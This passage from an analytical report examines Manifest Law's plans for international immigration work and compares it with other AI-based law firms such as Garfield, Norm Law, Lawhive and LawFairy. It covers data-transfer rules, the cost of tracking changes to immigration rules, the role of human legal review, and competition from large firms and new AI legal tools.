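Some countries that restrict exports of personal data make exceptions for visa work. Since March 2024, China has exempted transfers needed for a contract the person is party to, and its rules list visa applications as an example. This exemption would help with an individual visa case, but it might not cover feeding every employee's salary into a forecasting tool, because most of those employees aren't applying for visas.

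These rules conflict with the central database that makes Manifest's service attractive. The company could reduce the conflict by sending the central team only what it needs. To track the designer's progress, for example, an account manager in New York needs the status and dates of her application, but not her medical history.

### Keeping the rules current

Immigration rules change often. On 1 and 2 April 2026 alone, Fragomen published alerts about a new registration process in the Czech Republic, higher fees for permanent residence and citizenship in Canada, and new Canadian recruitment requirements for low-wage jobs.

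Suppose each of 100 countries makes five changes a year that affect work visas. That is 500 changes, or about two every working day. For each one, someone has to:

1. notice the change and find the official text;
2. work out what it means and when it starts;
3. update the software, keeping the old rule for cases it still covers;
4. test the new version on a few sample cases;
5. find the open cases and future renewals it affects.

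Software can do much of the first and last steps. An AI model can also draft a summary and suggest new code. But someone who knows the country's law needs to check the meaning.

For instance, Germany raised the general Blue Card salary threshold from €48,300 to €50,700 in January 2026. A designer earning €50,000 would have met the threshold in December but not in January. Before anyone updates the software, a German lawyer should determine which threshold applies if she applied in December and the office decided in January.

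At three hours each, checking 500 changes a year would take 1,500 hours, less than one full-time job. But no single lawyer knows 100 legal systems, so Manifest would need 100 people for about 15 hours each. Partner firms could do this, but they would be helping to build a tool that might eventually replace some of their work. Manifest should probably pay them separately for the checking and record who approved each rule.

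Manifest Law tells employers that an in-house team monitors policy changes and that it has teams in several global hubs. At the end of November, however, its website listed only two offices, both in the US. The four government advisers it presents to global employers, including a former USCIS director and a former immigration judge, all built their careers in the US system. They are well placed to explain a new American policy, but the firm names no one alongside them who checks the rules for Canada or Singapore.

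Some changes never appear in an official text. DiRaimondo said that during the first Trump administration, USCIS often changed its approach through requests for evidence, without changing the regulations. She also said decisions on E-2 investor visas vary greatly between US consulates. A team that only watched government websites would miss both. A local lawyer with many cases would notice them, and Manifest's software might detect them once it had enough cases in the country. In most of the 100 countries, that would take years.

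### Central consistency or an established local firm

Mishin's complaint about uneven quality and scattered reports is reasonable. An HR manager with staff in 15 countries may spend hours each month combining spreadsheets from 15 firms, and may not learn that one firm is slow until an employee misses a start date. A central team can set the same response times everywhere and compare the results. It can also drop a partner firm that performs poorly, which is hard for an employer that sends the firm only two cases a year.

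But Manifest's established rivals offer central systems too. Erickson runs its cases through its own platform, Aurora, and Fragomen has a technology subsidiary. Manifest would have an advantage only if local teams did the legal work itself in its software, so that it could see how they reach a result as well as when. It can require this of its own employees, but a good local firm with plenty of other clients may refuse.

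Local firms are strongest where the written rules explain little. A lawyer in Berlin may know which immigration office takes four months to answer and what its officials want to see in a job description. She can speak to them in German, and she will still be there if there is a problem with the designer's permit in two years. A new two-person Manifest office could hire someone with that knowledge, but the office would lose most of the knowledge if that person left.

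An employer that moves only a few people a year to each of many countries would probably gain the most from a central service, even if partner firms do nearly all the legal work. One that sends 50 people a year to Germany has more reason to hire a strong German firm directly and ask it for better reports. In both cases, the contract should name the adviser and the responsible company in each country. Manifest's American entities already disclaim responsibility for each other's mistakes, so an employer should check before signing whether a similar clause covers mistakes by foreign partners, such as a missed deadline in Toronto.

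## How other AI-based law firms are built

Several newer companies resemble Manifest more closely than the established immigration networks do, because they also provide legal services instead of only selling software to lawyers. Garfield collects small debts in England, Norm Law advises large investors in the US, and Lawhive handles everyday legal problems in both countries. LawFairy, the British firm that applies coded rules to visa and nationality cases, competes for some of the work King wants in London.

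| Firm | Work | Who is behind it | What the software does before a lawyer looks | Price | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest Law | Mainly US work visas and green cards | Several firms under one brand, supplied by Manifest OS | Helps collect documents, fill in forms and draft | Fixed fee per case, with refunds on some plans | About 3,000 engagements by April 2026 |
| Garfield | Debts of up to £10,000 | A lawyer and a physicist founded it | Drafts nearly every document before trial | Flat fee per document | Over 600 claims started, one contested trial won |
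| Norm Law | Deals, funds and technology contracts | A law partnership tied to the software company Norm Ai | Completes the first draft | Fee per deal | Large clients, but no public success rate |
| Lawhive | Divorce, housing, property and consumer disputes | An investor-backed company with UK and Arizona firms | Almost everything in a simple divorce, less in a dispute | Usually a fixed fee | Revenue above $35 million a year |
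| LawFairy | UK visas, sponsorship and citizenship | A British firm; ownership unclear | Applies the rules and flags cases that need judgement | Unclear | One successful client, with a solicitor's help |

Most of these results come from the firms themselves. LegalOS, the three-person American company that prepares work visa petitions, is more like Manifest than LawFairy is. *Lawhive, a startup using AI to reimagine the general practice law firm* (Kahn, 2026) lists LegalOS among the start-ups that provide legal services themselves.

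### Narrow work lets the software do more

Garfield shows how much software can do when the work hardly varies. A freelancer with an unpaid invoice uploads her documents, and the software drafts a letter demanding payment. If the debtor ignores it, the software drafts the court claim. She approves each document, pays a flat fee and never has to speak to a lawyer. The fee for a letter was £2 when New Law Journal (2025) reported on the firm's launch.

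Philip Young, a former City litigator, founded Garfield with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Young told Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, that fixed rules control the language model and that a lawyer checks everything it writes before it goes out. The SRA, which authorised the firm in May 2025, said the software would not be able to propose case law. This removes the best-known source of invented citations. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces.

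In June 2026 Garfield won its first contested trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, had sued a client who refused to pay her £7,000 in fees. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, she used Garfield to write the claim, answer a counterclaim, draft four witness statements and prepare the trial documents. A barrister, Dominic Li, then argued the case for three hours at Wandsworth County Court, and the judge awarded her the full sum.

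Borman (2026), in *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First*, put her legal costs at about £400, probably excluding court fees. The low price matters because the winner of a small claim usually can't recover lawyers' fees from the loser.

One win is limited evidence, since she may have had a good case and a good barrister. But the opposing solicitor and barrister had a strong incentive to look for mistakes in Garfield's papers, and a visa petition has no opposing lawyers to do that.

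Young thinks human review may soon add more risk than it removes, because Garfield's lawyers rarely change a document. This is weak evidence, because a reviewer who has stopped reading carefully would also change nothing. Garfield can also still check everything, since its 600 claims in just over a year come to about 12 a week.

LawFairy relies even more heavily on rules, so Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* does not class it as an AI firm. Sebastian Jenks, LawFairy's head of commercial, told Thomas that most cases in its field depend on objective criteria. The system flags the rest, such as those that depend on whether someone is telling the truth, and a user can bring in a regulated adviser with one click.

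Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, warned that such a system may not recognise when an exception applies. Similarly, if the engineer entered the wrong occupation code, the software would check her salary against the wrong rate.

Manifest's O-1 petitions need more argument than Garfield's debt claims, so Manifest's lawyers have more to do. Ordinary Skilled Worker applications are much closer to debt claims. In London, Manifest may therefore face competitors that sell a product that clients use mostly without a lawyer, and King's promise of more time with lawyers will appeal mainly to employers that want advice as well as an application.

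### Norm Law's investors are also its clients

Norm Law began in November 2025 and works for financial companies. Its chair, Mike Schmidtberger, previously chaired the large US firm Sidley Austin. In *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026), he describes a typical assignment. A company's in-house lawyers email the task to an AI agent, which produces the first version. A senior associate reviews and improves it, and a partner is responsible for the result.

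*We build the interface between law and AI*, the website of the software company Norm Ai, describes Norm Law as an independent law firm that buys Norm Ai's technology and services. Wooff calls Norm Law a "captive firm" of Norm Ai. Both descriptions could be accurate, because lawyers can own a partnership and still depend on one supplier for most of their first drafts. Manifest Law PLLC may have a similar relationship with Manifest OS.

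The bigger difference from Manifest is that some of Norm Law's clients are also investors in Norm Ai. Blackstone and Bain Capital Ventures both use Norm Law, and both took part in the $120 million funding round that Norm Ai (2026) announced in July 2026, at a valuation of $1.2 billion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former Sidley Leader Embraces ‘Future,’ Joining AI Law Firm*, Blackstone's own lawyers helped to build the law firm.

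This gave Norm Law demanding clients from the start, while Manifest has to find thousands of engineers and employers. But praise from clients who own shares in the software company is weak evidence of quality. Repeat work from large clients with no stake in Norm Ai would be stronger evidence, because their in-house lawyers can judge a contract far better than an engineer can judge her own petition.

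Norm Law has expanded more cautiously than Manifest plans to. It opened in Washington in August 2026 with four partners, two of them new, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Norm Law Opens DC Office* (2026). One of the new partners came from Blackstone, where she led work on commercial contracts.

### Lawhive grows by buying law firms

Lawhive's lawyers work through three regulated firms, two in the UK and one in Arizona, Kahn reported in February 2026. The two UK firms are presumably Lawhive Legal, the ABS it set up, and Woodstock Legal Services, which it bought in 2025. Woodstock's lawyers are consultants who keep a share of their fees. The purchase added 50 of them to the roughly 300 lawyers already working with Lawhive, according to Legal Futures' *Acquisition and US ABS first for Lawhive after footballers invest*.

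Lawhive also bought an Arizona firm in its first American deal. In March 2026 it announced a New York office and a team to buy more firms. Immigration is one of its target fields, so it could bid against Manifest for some practices, although it prefers firms that serve individuals. It promises that the firms it buys will stay legally independent, which most states would require.

Artificial Lawyer's *ALSP Lawhive Buys Woodstock As SMB Market Evolves* (2025) questioned whether this was really an AI company buying a law firm, and saw Lawhive more as a modern legal services business expanding through purchases. That seems fair. Lawhive's chief executive, Pierre Proner, said revenue had risen sevenfold in a year to more than $35 million, but some of that presumably came from the firms it bought, so the increase doesn't show how much the software helped.

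Proner also said that Lawhive's lawyers can earn up to 2.8 times what a traditional practice would pay. But $35 million divided among about 500 lawyers is $70,000 each, before Lawhive takes its share. Many of them must have joined recently or do only part of their work through the platform. Manifest's promise that lawyers will "earn 3x more" should be checked the same way once the firm publishes its revenue.

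Even with purchases, Lawhive took about five years to establish regulated firms in two countries.

### Why not sell the software to existing firms?

Harvey and Legora instead sell AI systems to law firms, whose lawyers remain responsible for the advice. This makes it easier to expand abroad, because a software supplier doesn't need an immigration adviser's licence in Canada or a team in Berlin. But the supplier earns only the price of the software, and its customers decide how much to change the way they work.

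Mishin called refusing this route a "hard choice" and blamed existing firms' reliance on hourly billing, according to Artificial Lawyer's *NewMod Manifest OS Bags $60m at $750m Valuation* (2026). Ilya Fushman of Kleiner Perkins, which invested in Manifest, told Global Legal Post that much of the industry's value would go to companies that sell AI-native services.

Lawhive has tried both routes. It first offered automation software to small firms, but many were reluctant to buy it. Proner told Kahn that lawyers feared they would struggle to justify their fees if they spent less time on each case, even though many of them already charged fixed fees.

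His account supports Mishin's decision but not quite Mishin's reason for it. Most immigration lawyers charge fixed fees too, so hourly billing can't be the main thing stopping them from buying software. They may worry about what clients will think or lack the time to change how they work. Hourly billing may also be becoming less common. Legal Futures reported that Baker McKenzie, a global law firm, was moving away from it as the default in late 2026.

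Norm Ai set up an affiliated firm instead of selling to law firms, according to The Next Web's *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation to build AI-native law*, but it also supplies AI agents to companies' legal departments. Manifest OS could do something similar for large HR departments, though Manifest Law would lose the fees for any applications those departments prepared themselves.

### What Astra for Law changes

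On 17 September 2026 OpenAI released Astra for Law, which combines its GPT-6 Astra model with settings, tools and context for legal work. The company said in *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) that Harvey and Legora would be able to build their own products on it.

OpenAI launched Astra for Law with early access for selected firms, according to Lewallen (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms*, and large American firms such as Latham & Watkins and Ropes & Gray were working with OpenAI. On the same day, OpenAI announced 26 legal plugins for ChatGPT. Ambrogi (2026), in *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*, listed some that search American law, a firm's own documents or a company's contracts. Anthropic had already introduced a rival product, Claude for Legal.

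These tools are still imperfect. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on a test of professional work in 55 fields, including some law, up from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that this was not enough to take over a whole stream of legal work, but expected rapid improvement. The test is too broad to show how well the model would draft an O-1 letter. Still, a small immigration firm will probably soon be able to rent drafting software about as good as anything Manifest OS has built.

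### Would Manifest keep an advantage?

Manifest's best argument is that adopting a new model doesn't reorganise a law firm. If a conventional practice with ten lawyers starts using Astra for Law, its letters may take half as long, but someone still has to chase documents, connect to clients' HR systems, send invoices and answer worried employees. Proner says such administrative tasks can account for 70% of a small firm's costs. To change how that work is done, the partners would have to pay for new systems and retrain staff while keeping up with their cases. Manifest has already done much of this, and it can use better models as they arrive. If every firm can draft equally well, the one that handles the rest of the work most cheaply and reliably should win.

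The argument works less well against large firms, which can afford to reorganise. Wooff reports that Kirkland & Ellis is investing $500 million in its own AI platform. *HSF Kramer Wants To Show BigLaw Can Also Be AI-Native* (Martinson, 2026) reports that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wants to become AI-native. In immigration, Fragomen already has a technology subsidiary and far more clients than Manifest. If these firms cut their costs too, Manifest may have to lower its prices.

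Pranav Srivastava, a partner at an Indian law firm, told Thomas that some predictable legal work may never reach law firms because clients will do it themselves with AI. British law makes this unusually easy for sponsors, because they are allowed to give their sponsored workers free advice. An HR manager with a good AI tool could prepare routine Skilled Worker applications and pay a lawyer only for difficult ones. Manifest's London office would then lose the cases that are easiest to automate.

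Manifest has four assets that a rival can't simply rent from OpenAI, though they are not equally valuable.

**Case data.** A firm could use records of past petitions to learn which approaches work, but it needs many cases to detect a small improvement. If a new way of organising O-1 letters raised approvals from 93% to 95%, Manifest would need about 2,200 petitions prepared each way for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It had 3,000 engagements by April, across all kinds of case. Requests for evidence would be a more useful measure, since Manifest could detect a fall in their rate from 24% to 18% with about 700 petitions each way. Large rivals have more data, and LegalOS studied 12,000 successful petitions while it was still tiny.

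Workflow is probably the most durable advantage with employers, because changing firms is a nuisance once a company has connected its HR system, trained its managers and moved 200 workers' records into Manifest's portal. An engineer buying one petition doesn't have this reason to stay.

A trusted brand would help most with individuals, who can't easily judge legal work. Manifest's inconsistent approval rates don't yet give them much reason to trust it over another firm.

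Experienced lawyers such as Jeff Joseph attract clients but can leave the firm. Schmidtberger says Norm Law tries to keep what it learns about clients in its software, so that less is lost when a partner leaves. Manifest's edit log could serve the same purpose, although it won't record why a client trusts a particular lawyer.

Manifest seems likely to keep a lead over small conventional firms for a few years, mainly because reorganising is slow. It isn't clear that it has any lead over Fragomen. Its better opportunity may be mid-sized employers that want one system for several countries but are too small to get much attention from the largest firms.

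### AI-native firms in England and Wales

There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of AI-native firms in England and Wales. The SRA told Thomas that it authorised LawFairy the same way as any other firm, so there is no separate AI licence to count. An SRA list would also miss firms under other regulators, probably including Manifest.

At least half a dozen AI-based law firms have launched. Besides Garfield, LawFairy and Lawhive, they include Keith and Farringdon, which handle property purchases, and Conclusive Legal, which offers fixed-price litigation. Conclusive opened in November 2026, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026) reports that another start-up, which does commercial work, had more than 150 clients in its first six months.

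James Sutton, the founder of Carta Law, predicts that AI-native firms could make up 75% of the legal market within three years, according to *Rise of the machines* (Cox, 2026). He runs one himself, and his forecast depends heavily on what counts as AI-native. If a firm as large as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer can become AI-native by changing how it works, the share could rise quickly without new firms winning many clients.

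No other American AI-native start-up appears to have announced a London office. Lawhive expanded the other way, from the UK to the US. The closest parallel to Manifest's original British plan is Lina Law, a new Belgian firm whose technology company is incorporated in the UK. Its co-founder Franck-Victor Laurant wants to apply for an English ABS licence in 2027 because, he says, turning a technology company into a law firm is "much easier" in England than in Belgium (Hilborne, 2026, *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS*).
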